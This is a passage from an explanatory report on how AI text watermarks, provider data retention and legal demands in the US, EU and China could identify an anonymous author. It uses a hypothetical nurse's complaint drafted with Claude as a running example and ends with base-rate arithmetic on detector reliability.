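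It is less convincing for an investigator who starts with only the complaint. Each provider can search only its own outputs, so without a watermark the investigator may have to show the complaint to one company after another. A positive result from Anthropic's detector would single out Claude because, as Anthropic explains, other providers have different keys. This saves a little time for a police force with good contacts at every large provider, but it could save a private litigant several court applications.

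The watermark also outlasts the records. Suppose the nurse deletes the chat on the day she posts the complaint, and the hospital goes to the police six months later. Under Anthropic's ordinary terms, the draft would no longer be on its servers, but the post would still carry the mark. The police could learn that Claude was probably involved, which might shorten the hospital's list of suspects.

When both the provider's records and a watermark result are available, each can be checked against the other. If a long saved output matches the complaint but has no detectable watermark, the model may have repeated text the nurse had pasted in, whereas if the watermark is strong, the model probably chose most of the words. The nurse could use the lack of a detectable watermark against a claim that a machine had made up her complaint, although a saved prompt would settle the matter more directly.

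With a watermark, a provider can recognise its model's writing using a key, so it has one less reason to store everyone's answers. Users benefit only if the provider then deletes those answers. Anthropic has other reasons to keep them, such as letting people return to old chats, training models and looking for misuse.

### How long Anthropic keeps the text

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers the individual Free, Pro and Max plans. Its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers businesses, and its *API and data retention* gives more detail for developers, who use the model through an application programming interface (API) instead of the chat app.

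| Use of Claude | How long prompts and outputs remain |
|---|---|
| Personal chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days in back-end storage |
| Personal chats with training allowed | Up to 5 years in de-identified form |
| Chats in business products such as Claude for Work | Until deletion or the end of the organisation's chosen period; deleted chats leave back-end storage within 30 days |
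| Ordinary business use of the API | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| API use under a zero-retention agreement | No storage after the model has answered, with exceptions |
| Personal or business chats that safety software flags | Up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 years |

So if the nurse drafts the complaint in a personal account and doesn't delete it, it may stay there for years. Deleting it removes it from her chat history at once and from Anthropic's back-end storage within 30 days, unless an exception applies. For example, if she clicks the thumbs-up button under the draft, Anthropic keeps the data associated with her feedback for five years.

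Anthropic (2025) introduced the five-year period for training in a change of terms and gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide. The period applies to new or resumed chats if the user allows training. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but not out of training runs already in progress. De-identification should separate the nurse's account from the text, but the text can still match the complaint, and her prompt may still mention her ward or describe an incident that only a few people saw.

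Anthropic's business pages are not quite consistent about how long the company keeps API data. According to the privacy page, the company automatically deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. According to the developer documentation, it does not retain them at all by default, except with certain powerful models. Until the contract or the company clarifies this, a privacy officer would be safer assuming 30 days.

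#### What zero retention leaves out

Zero data retention, as Anthropic uses the term, means that Anthropic doesn't store prompts or answers once the model has replied. An organisation has to arrange this with the company. The arrangement doesn't cover personal plans or the ordinary chat windows of the Team and Enterprise plans. Even for developers who have it, some features are excluded. For example, batch processing stores data for 29 days, and uploaded files stay until they expire or someone deletes them. Anthropic can also keep text that its safety software flags or that the law requires it to keep.

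The most capable models have had stricter rules since 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of storage for models such as Claude Fable 5, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of variations of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. These controls protect users against a curious employee, but much less against a lawful demand for the same data.

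Customers objected to the 30-day rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic relented less than three months later, a month after OpenAI had announced a way to monitor its frontier models for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs. Under Anthropic's new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, eligible customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and decide how long to keep it. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI's policy also lets customers store this data themselves.

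"Zero retention" may mean only that the provider keeps nothing. If the hospital is the customer, the record of the nurse's chat could end up in the hospital's own storage, where she would least want it. Anthropic calls the material Sealed Safety Data, which suggests that a customer can't simply open it, but a privacy officer should ask who can.

These periods don't apply to ChatGPT or Gemini, since OpenAI and Google set their own. But it isn't unusual for a provider to keep a chat for some time after the user deletes it. Krishna and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations for 30 days after users deleted their history, and could review them for abuse.

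### When another company holds the records

Many people use Claude without dealing with Anthropic directly. An employer may buy access through a cloud company, or a small firm may build a writing app on top of the model. The watermark is the same in each case, but someone other than Anthropic can hold the records.

| How the user reaches Claude | Who processes the text for the customer |
|---|---|
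| Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon |
| Google Cloud, in the version that Anthropic manages | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, in the version that Google manages | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |

Amazon's products for running Claude have confusingly similar names, and a hospital's records could be with either Amazon or Anthropic, depending on which product it bought. Anthropic says that, for the covered models, the data retained for 30 days stays in Amazon's environment when customers use Bedrock and in Google's when they use Google Cloud's Agent Platform. After a positive watermark test, an investigator would still go to Anthropic, which might have no record of the complaint.

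If the nurse uses a letter-writing app that calls Claude through the API, Anthropic knows the developer's account and the developer knows the nurse's. Finding her may then take two requests, one to trace the text to the app and one to trace it to her. The developer can also keep a copy for as long as its terms allow, even if Anthropic has deleted its own. Some developers may also send Anthropic profiles of their end customers. These contain no prompts or outputs, but Anthropic keeps them until the developer deletes them.

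The nurse takes the greatest risk by using the hospital's own subscription. Anthropic offers a Compliance API that gives access to chats, files and session transcripts from an organisation's accounts. Transcripts of sessions in its Claude Code and Cowork apps on an employee's computer remain available for six years by default. Chat content is kept for the period the organisation sets, unless the user deletes it sooner. A hospital with this access might find the complaint without asking Anthropic, and keeping the watermark detector private would not prevent this.

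### What the EU's Code says about logging

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* covers records in Sub-measure 1.1.3, "Fingerprinting or logging (optional)". Logging means saving the outputs so the provider can later check a text against them. Fingerprinting replaces each output with a shorter code derived from it, much as a music-recognition app identifies a song without comparing whole recordings. The Code suggests direct logging may suit text, while fingerprints may be better for sound and images.

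A provider that signs the Code doesn't have to do either. It can add them to its other marking methods, but logging or fingerprinting alone does not meet the Code's quality requirements. If a signatory does keep such a log, several conditions apply:

- The log covers output data only, and has to be secure and protective of privacy.
- It has to comply with EU data protection law and respect the protection of journalists' sources.
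- Users can read the logging policy and control what the provider logs, how it stores the data, who has access and for how long.
- The provider deletes the logged outputs securely and immediately once they have served their purpose.

The Code adds that none of this creates a general commitment to log, monitor or retain prompts, so a provider can't cite this measure as the reason for keeping everyone's conversations.

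A strict reading of "output data" would exclude the account number, since the model didn't write it. A log without account numbers could show that Claude produced the complaint but not that the nurse asked for it. The Code doesn't explicitly exclude account numbers, and the rule on user control makes it harder to leave them out, because the provider has to know which entry is the nurse's if she wants to delete it. The provider could solve this by giving her a random deletion code with each answer and storing only that code beside the text.

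In 2023, Krishna and colleagues worried that people would use the right to erasure in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to escape detection. They argued that detecting AI text was reason enough to override erasure requests temporarily. The Code gives users more control than that over any log that a signatory keeps for detection.

Its reach is limited, though. The European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026) describes the Code as voluntary and says enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they adhere to it. The sub-measure concerns logs that help a provider recognise its own output. It does not appear to govern the chat history a user sees in an app, or the 30 days of prompts and outputs that Anthropic keeps to look for misuse. Anthropic's help page on marking describes watermarks and signed file metadata but does not mention a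 detection log. The company can therefore follow the Code's optional rule by keeping no such log and still have the nurse's whole conversation on file for other reasons.

### Questions to put to a provider

A user, a privacy officer or a regulator could start with these:

- How long do prompts and outputs stay on the servers if the user deletes nothing, and how long after she deletes them?
- Which events extend that period, such as a safety flag, a click on a feedback button or permission to train, and does the provider tell the user when one occurs?
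- Can employees search the stored outputs for a piece of text, who may do so, and does an independent log record each search?
- After the provider deletes or de-identifies a text, does anything remain that connects it to an account?
- Can the employer or other organisation that pays for the account read or search the user's chats?
- If the model runs on another company's cloud or inside another company's app, who stores the text, and whose retention terms apply?
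- Under a zero-retention agreement, does the customer have to store a copy itself, and who can decrypt it?
- Does the provider keep a separate log for recognising its own output, does that log include account details, and how can a user switch it off?

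## Finding out what authorities can obtain

Suppose the hospital tells the police that the nurse's complaint reveals details about a patient, and the police open an investigation. They could ask Anthropic for a detection result, which would show that Claude was probably involved in the complaint, and for a search of its records, which could show whose account received it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the police can run the detection test without going to a judge, but they usually need a formal legal demand to get the records.

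### Running the detector

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* commits every signatory to giving law enforcement and regulators free use of its detector, with no limit on the number of requests. Anthropic has signed the Code and lists both groups among those eligible for its private preview. Signatories can set access controls and check that an applicant has a legitimate need, but the Code does not require a court order or suspicion of a crime.

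That is less surprising than it sounds, because the police already have the text they want to test. But unlimited requests would also let them test every post on a nurses' forum. With a shared key, the results would show which members who post under their own names probably use Claude, though they couldn't link two anonymous posts to the same person.

The Code allows a signatory to use a text submitted to its detector only to look for the marks and for a few other purposes, such as preventing abuse. The signatory must delete the text immediately afterwards. So when the police submit the complaint, Anthropic shouldn't compare it with its stored chats, and the police have to request that search separately.

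A positive watermark test could help the police get a search warrant. They have to give a judge good reason to think that this particular company holds evidence, and a positive test for Claude is a better reason than a guess. A warrant doesn't require certainty, so the test could help even though Anthropic warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive".

### Legal demands in the United States

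The main American law here is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with email and remote computing in mind. It requires investigators to give a stronger justification for obtaining more revealing data.

| Demand | Who has to approve it | What it typically obtains |
|---|---|---|
| **Subpoena** | Often no judge | Name, email address, payment details, login times |
| **Court order** under section 2703(d) of the Act | A judge, if specific facts suggest that the data is relevant | Other records about the account, without the text of chats |
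| **Search warrant** | A judge, if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Prompts and answers |
| **Preservation request** under section 2703(f) | No judge | Nothing yet, but the provider has to keep a copy for 90 days while the agency seeks one of the other three |

Whether the Act covers chatbots isn't quite settled. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does. Courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication for more than 20 years, and have treated search queries as its content. A prompt is much like a search query, and the model's answer is content too. The federal government seems to agree, since one of its agents cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may just have reused a template for email warrants.

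Company policies differ as well. OpenAI says it gives American investigators the content of chats only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy that mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant". However, the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts.

The first row of the table is the most worrying for the nurse, because the hospital mainly wants a name. Some federal agencies can issue administrative subpoenas without a judge's approval. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that the Department of Homeland Security sent 21 of them to the discussion site Reddit in the second half of 2025. The ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers, describes one that targeted a man's Google account after he sent a four-sentence email to a government prosecutor. Immigration officials have withdrawn some of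 these subpoenas after users went to court or companies resisted.

A subpoena of this kind usually starts from a known account, but the police have only an anonymous complaint. To find the account, Anthropic would have to search the content of many people's chats. An investigator could argue that a subpoena is enough because Anthropic would hand over only a name, while the nurse's lawyer could argue that searching private conversations requires a warrant. In the one well-documented American case of this kind, the government got a warrant.

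### A warrant that began with the words of a chat

That case became public in October 2025, when *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025) reported the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (Winston & Strawn, 2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in the District of Maine.

Federal agents were trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and repeated some of the prompts and answers. As Pfefferkorn explains in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025), the government then obtained a warrant for the account of whoever had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific answers. The government asked for the user's name, address, payment data and other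 conversations, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet.

In this case, OpenAI matched records under a court order, and the police could use the same approach on the nurse's complaint. The spreadsheet's contents aren't public, so the case doesn't show how well the search worked or how far back it could go.

Pfefferkorn considers this warrant acceptable because its terms were narrow enough to make a false match very unlikely. She is more concerned about what she calls reverse prompt warrants, which investigators would use to identify everyone who entered a certain kind of prompt. Investigators have similarly demanded that Google identify everyone who searched for a phrase, or everyone whose phone was near a crime scene. Warrants of the second kind, known as geofence warrants, came to make up more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. Google eventually changed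 how it stores location data so that it could no longer comply with them.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, in which police had used a geofence warrant to find a man who robbed a credit union. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the Court held that police carry out a search when they get location history from a company. The Court left the lower court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the 6–3 majority that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

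Kagan's reasoning seems to fit chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people now use for ordinary things. But Pfefferkorn predicted before the ruling that it wouldn't settle the matter for AI, because many lower courts had read the Court's previous major decision on digital privacy narrowly.

Even a generous reading of *Chatrie* may not help the nurse much. A warrant for every user who asked about unsafe staffing would cover thousands of innocent people, and a judge might well refuse it, but a warrant for the account that received these exact 500 tokens would probably lead to one person. She is better protected by the requirement that police have probable cause to believe somebody committed a crime, since complaining about staffing isn't a crime.

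### Production orders in the EU

Until recently, police in one EU country who wanted data from a company in another usually had to go through the other country's authorities, which could take months. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets them send a European Production Order directly to the company's representative in the EU. The company normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Police can also send a European Preservation Order, which requires the company to keep the data for 60 days, and they can extend it by another 30.

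Here too, authorities can get a user's name more easily than the content of a chat. A prosecutor can order a company to identify a user in connection with any criminal offence. An order for the content of a chat needs a judge's approval, and the offence generally has to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for crimes such as child abuse and terrorism. If the nurse's alleged offence carried at most two years, the police could ask who she was but couldn't use this kind of order to read the chat in which she drafted the complaint.

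The Regulation may not cover every chatbot. It covers services that let users communicate with each other and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A chat app that keeps years of conversations arguably fits the second description, but an API that keeps nothing after it responds fits it poorly. Police can also still use national law and older forms of cooperation between countries.

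Under the Regulation, orders normally go to the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If the nurse used the hospital's subscription, that would often be the hospital. Anthropic takes a similar approach everywhere, and in its report on government requests it encourages agencies to approach its business customers directly where possible. A nurse who complains about her employer would then depend on it to resist the order.

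A production order applies only to data the company holds when the order arrives. It doesn't require the company to keep everyone's data in case the police need it later.

### How often governments ask

Both companies publish counts of government requests. "Content" here means prompts and answers, and "non-content" means account details such as names and email addresses.

| | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
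|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

The 2026 figures, from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, add up to 794 requests in six months, about 11 times as many as in the second half of 2024. Anthropic's transparency hub, last updated in July 2026, had no government request figures for 2026 yet.

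These numbers are small for services of this size. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so an ordinary user is very unlikely to appear in the table, though the nurse is more likely to because somebody is looking for her.

Companies don't hand over data every time authorities request it. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, 146 of the 224 non-content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. A government can make an emergency request without a warrant or subpoena if somebody's life or physical safety is in danger, and the company decides whether to help. Anthropic disclosed data in both of its content cases, which covered eight accounts, and in seven of its 20 other cases. It also received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts.

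National security demands don't appear in the table. American companies can report these only in broad ranges, and Anthropic's figure for 2024 is "0-99".

These figures also leave out civil lawsuits. If the police lost interest, the hospital could still sue the unknown author for defamation and send Anthropic a civil subpoena for the author's name. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it generally prevents a private party from getting the chats this way, but not the account details. Many American courts also require a plaintiff to show some evidence for its claim before unmasking an anonymous critic. OpenAI (2026) has a procedure for civil requests and says it notifies users before disclosing anything, where that is legally possible and appropriate. A nurse who gets such a notice has a chance to object.

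### The New York Times case: deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep

The best-known court order about chatbot records also came from a civil case, in which no user was accused of anything. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their models, and other news organisations joined in. The publishers wanted to see ChatGPT's answers to users and complained that OpenAI was deleting some of the evidence.

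In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. It made no commitment that satisfied her, and on 13 May she ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order explicitly covered data that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

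OpenAI objected twice and lost. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that in June, District Judge Sidney Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some people delete their chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If the nurse had drafted the complaint with ChatGPT that month and deleted the chat the same evening, for reasons unrelated to copyright, OpenAI would still have had to keep it.

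Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, explained that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API use. The court treated the Enterprise and Edu versions as outside the order's scope. The order also didn't affect API customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or answers.

#### How the order ended

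On 9 October 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved an agreement negotiated by the two sides, the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) summarises its terms. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended as of 26 September, but it had to keep most of what it had already set aside. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but it had to keep preserving data from certain accounts, which an appendix listed by internet domain.

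European privacy law therefore didn't prevent the original order from covering European users, but it probably helped remove their chats from the archive later. An American user's deleted chat from the summer of 2025 could still be there.

Lightcap says that only a small legal and security team can access the archive and that OpenAI can use it only to meet legal obligations. These limits protect users from curious employees and from use of their chats in training. They offer less protection against the police, since complying with a valid warrant is also a legal obligation.

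#### The dispute over a sample of chats

The news organisations also asked to read 20 million conversations, which OpenAI had drawn at random from consumer chats held between December 2022 and November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) noted that the sample left out business and API customers. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, it also left out temporary and deleted chats, so it didn't include the deleted conversations in the separate archive.

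OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang refused, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He also rejected the argument that producing the logs would invade users' privacy (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*), finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the evidence (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and told the parties to agree on a way to de-identify these too (order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

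If one of the nurse's chats were in the sample, de-identification would have the same limits as in Anthropic's training data. Someone who had the published complaint could search the sample for a sentence from it, then read the prompts around the draft. Court restrictions on the logs would limit such a search, though, and the chance that her chat was in a random sample from many billions would be well under 1%.

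The dispute then turned to what OpenAI could find in its own records. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish the company, which they accused of hiding and destroying evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that they accused it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content. These are one side's accusations, but they show how opponents in a lawsuit may challenge a provider's statement that it can't search its records, because they can question its employees under oath.

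### China's rule for text without a visible label

American courts can make a provider keep records once a dispute has begun, while China requires some records from the start. China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI output, including text, and a hidden label in file metadata.

A provider may supply content without the visible label to a user who asks for it, if its terms make the user responsible for labelling the content. It must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content. Another Chinese regulation, in force since January 2023, requires providers of such services to verify their users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number, so the logs can lead to a person as well as an account.

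If the nurse lived in China, she would presumably want her complaint without a label saying that a machine had helped write it. Asking for unlabelled text would create the record that could identify her. The rule doesn't clearly require the provider to store the complaint itself, so the log might show only that she received unlabelled text on a certain evening. Combined with a short list of suspects and the time of the post, that could be enough to identify her.

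Under the Chinese rule, a provider that gives a user unlabelled text must keep a log, so it can't promise that user it will delete the log next week. The EU's Code makes logging optional and doesn't require a log in exchange for omitting the label.

### What tracking dots revealed about the people who printed

For decades, many colour laser printers have marked their pages with a repeated pattern of yellow dots, each less than a millimetre across, that most owners never notice. The US Secret Service acknowledged that the dots came from a deal with selected manufacturers, ostensibly to catch counterfeiters. Printer owners had no means of reading what the dots on their own pages revealed.

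That changed in October 2005, when EFF decoded the dots from one line of Xerox printers. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* announced that the dots contained the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number. The team had photographed them with a $60 children's microscope. Cheung reported in *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* that the work took about a week once the printouts had arrived and cost less than $1,000.

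EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a simple code, laid out as a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows. Each column can hold a binary number. Seven rows are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the other is for checking errors. If the column for the day has dots in the rows worth 16 and 4, the page was printed on the 20th.

Once EFF had published the guide, anyone could read the dots on these pages, because the secret was the design of the code, which was the same for every printer in the line. Claude's watermark should be harder to expose this way, because its general method is already public and its secret is a key. If Anthropic's description is accurate, a stranger who obtained the key would also learn less than someone reading the dots, since the watermark has no equivalent of a serial number. Even a serial number identifies only a machine, and to identify a person, an investigator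 also needs a sales record, a warranty card or a log of who used the printer.

#### Reality Winner and the print log

People often cite tracking dots as the reason the US government caught Reality Winner, an intelligence agency contractor who leaked a top secret report to the news site The Intercept in 2017. The site published scans of the pages, and the Sun Journal reported that the security blogger Rob Graham had found dots in them that showed when the document was printed.

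The government's account of the search doesn't mention dots. In *Criminal Complaint* (2017), the FBI agent Garrick wrote that The Intercept had contacted the agency on 30 May and given it a copy of the report. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out. The agency checked its records and found that six people had printed the report. It then checked their desk computers and found that only Winner had been in email contact with The Intercept. She confessed to an FBI agent on 3 June, two days before The Intercept published the scans.

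The published scans therefore can't have led the FBI to her. The copy that the agency received earlier may also have had dots, and investigators may have read them, since Garrick notes that his affidavit leaves out some of what he knew. But they didn't need the dots to identify her. Fortune (2017) called the traces on her work computers a far bigger giveaway.

A watermark in the nurse's text might show the hospital which company to approach, much as the creases led the agency to check its print records. Her name would come from the record of who received the text. If she had used the hospital's own subscription, the hospital could check its own logs, as Winner's employer did.

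### Which promises a court can override

Providers make several promises that seem to protect a user like the nurse. A company can make each one sincerely and still have to act differently if it receives a valid order.

| What the provider promises | What an authority can do about it |
|---|---|
| It deletes chats after a set time | Order it to stop deleting, as the court did with OpenAI; data that is already gone stays gone |
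| Its staff don't read or search chats | Order it to search, as the Maine warrant did |
| It demands a warrant for the content of chats | Get the warrant, or ask only for account details, which often takes less |
| It tells users about requests | Obtain an order that forbids it to tell them |
| It never stores the chats | Get nothing from past chats, unless an exception applied |

A provider's strongest promise is not to keep records at all. The preservation order did not affect OpenAI's zero-retention customers, and Google can no longer answer geofence warrants because it changed what it stored. Exceptions weaken this protection, such as Anthropic's exception for text that its safety software flags.

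It also covers the past better than the future. In 2021 the Swiss email company Proton, which didn't normally log its users' internet addresses, had to start logging those of a French climate activist after an order from the Swiss authorities. Such an order requires a known account. The police would have no account to watch if they had only the nurse's published complaint and her provider had stored nothing when it wrote the draft.

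A watermark with no account information in it offers similar protection. Authorities could force Anthropic to test the nurse's complaint or hand over the key, but neither would reveal a name that isn't in the text. A government could pressure a provider to start using a separate key for each user, but that would affect only complaints she writes after the change.

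## Testing whether a user can confirm or dispute where a text came from

Police officers can apply to use Anthropic's detector to find out whether Claude helped write the nurse's complaint, but the nurse can't, and neither can a patient who reads the complaint online. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all let anyone check a picture for signs that their models made it, but none of them lets the general public check plain text.

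### What a reader can check today

The patient has only the words of the complaint. This was the position in early December 2026:

| | Does the text carry a watermark? | Who can test text? | What can anyone test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | Yes, worldwide, on supported models | Listed kinds of organisation and some business customers, on application | Files to which Claude attached a signed label |
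| **Gemini** | Yes | No public tool | Images, video and audio |
| **ChatGPT** | By default only in the EU, for eligible users | Approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case | Images and audio |

Besides the police and the media, Anthropic gives access to fact-checkers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU. Some companies can also get access if the AI Act requires them to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access but has given no date.

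Users can check where a file came from more easily than where a text came from. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is a web page that looks for the signed note Claude attaches to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images. It runs in the visitor's browser, so Anthropic never receives the file. The page doesn't check text, and copying words out of a file doesn't copy the note.

*SynthID Detector* (Google, 2025) described an early version of Google's detector for invited journalists, media professionals and researchers, which accepted text, images and audio. On 7 October 2026, Kohli (2026) announced a public version in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, but Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists only images, video and audio for it. A reader who uploads a screenshot of the complaint will get a result for the picture, not for the words in it.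 Google's published SynthID code for text doesn't help either, because testing for Gemini's watermark requires Gemini's key.

OpenAI was the last to adopt text watermarks, and its method, textGrain, also hides a statistical signal in the model's choice of words. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported on 6 October that ChatGPT text in the EU would carry the mark within weeks, while developers anywhere could switch it on for some models. If a nurse in Ohio drafts her complaint with ChatGPT, the text has no watermark by default, however much of it ChatGPT wrote.

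The patient could paste the complaint into a chatbot and ask whether the chatbot wrote it, but the answer would be a guess unless the company has connected the chatbot to its detector.

Even if every company opened its detector, the patient would have to know which one to ask. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies that all run the same open model, each with its own key. A reader would have to check a text with 100 detectors. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, independently of the others, there is also a 63% chance that at least one will flag a text written by a person.

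Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal started this line of work, said he was "gratified" by the EU AI Act but "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because a company can fully comply while the person looking at the content learns nothing.

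### What the EU's Code promises the public

In Europe, Sub-measure 2.1.2 of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* commits signatories to open their detection tools to the general public wherever the public may come across the signatories' output. The tools must be free, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of requests.

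A provider can limit access to the watermark test if only a few people will see the output, as with a tool inside a company, and effective safeguards keep it from spreading. For free-form text, which people can copy and paste without a file around it, the provider can also limit the test to verified experts, because the results are less reliable and might mislead everyone else.

This exception must be temporary. It lasts until more reliable methods emerge and become the state of the art, but the sub-measure sets no date or level of accuracy at which it ends. A provider could keep its text detector closed for years and still comply.

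A regulator could use the wording to seek partial access, since a provider may restrict access only "to the extent that" the test is less reliable. Reliability depends heavily on the length of the text. In OpenAI's tests, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens and about 95% of those of 400. One could argue that a provider should open its detector for long texts first and keep it closed for short posts.

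Whoever runs a test can ask for the result as a digitally signed file. The file must contain at least the time, an identifier for the detection tool and a hash of the text, which is a short code computed from it. Changing a single comma produces a different hash. An accused person who gets the file can therefore check that the accuser tested the right text and didn't invent the result, but the signature doesn't guarantee that the result is correct.

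Under Sub-measure 2.1.3, Anthropic would have to treat the nurse's complaint as privacy-sensitive, keep it confidential and delete it straight after the test. It could keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time. The Code also encourages providers, where technically feasible, to ask only for a derivative of the text that doesn't reveal its meaning. If the nurse had access to the detector, these rules would reduce the risk of checking a draft before posting it.

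A provider that replaces its detector has to make sure the new one still recognises old marks, so that a dispute in 2030 about a text from 2026 can still be tested.

### California's rule leaves text out

CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI content. Several states have passed laws, however. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and lawmakers later moved its start date to 2 August 2026. The Act requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users to offer a free, public tool that shows whether their system created or altered an image, a video or a piece of audio. It doesn't cover text, so it doesn't stop a provider from keeping a text detector closed to the public.

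California is stricter than the Code about what the tool may collect. The provider can't collect or keep personal information about people who use the tool, except contact details from someone who sends feedback and agrees to be contacted. It also can't keep submitted content longer than it needs to comply with the law. The tool has to show any data it finds about the system that made the file but must hide data that could be linked to a particular user.

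Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, asked Google whether people could use its public detector without an account and learned that they must log in through Google, Apple or OpenAI. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, adds that the site deletes each upload after returning a result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours, and that it limits daily use and bans automated bulk checks. It is debatable whether a compulsory login complies with California's ban on collecting personal information. If a text detector required the same login, its operator would also learn who was worried about which text.

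### How far to trust a positive result

Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays, of which Claude wrote 10 and students wrote the other 990 without help. The detector catches 90% of the watermarked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 9 essays by Claude and about 10 by students, so a flagged essay is slightly more likely to be a student's own work than Claude's.

If Claude wrote only one essay in 1,000, the detector still wrongly flags about 10 essays but correctly flags only 0.9 on average, so about one flag in 12 is right. The detector's error rates haven't changed, but there are fewer marked essays for it to find.

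In general, if r is the share of marked texts among those tested (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f).

A tutor who tests one essay because it cites books that don't exist starts from a much higher base rate than a university that tests everybody. If half of such essays came from Claude, 99% of the flags among them would be right. The probability that a flag is right can therefore be 8%, 48% or 99%, depending on the base rate. The detector can't supply that rate because it has no information about why somebody submitted the text.

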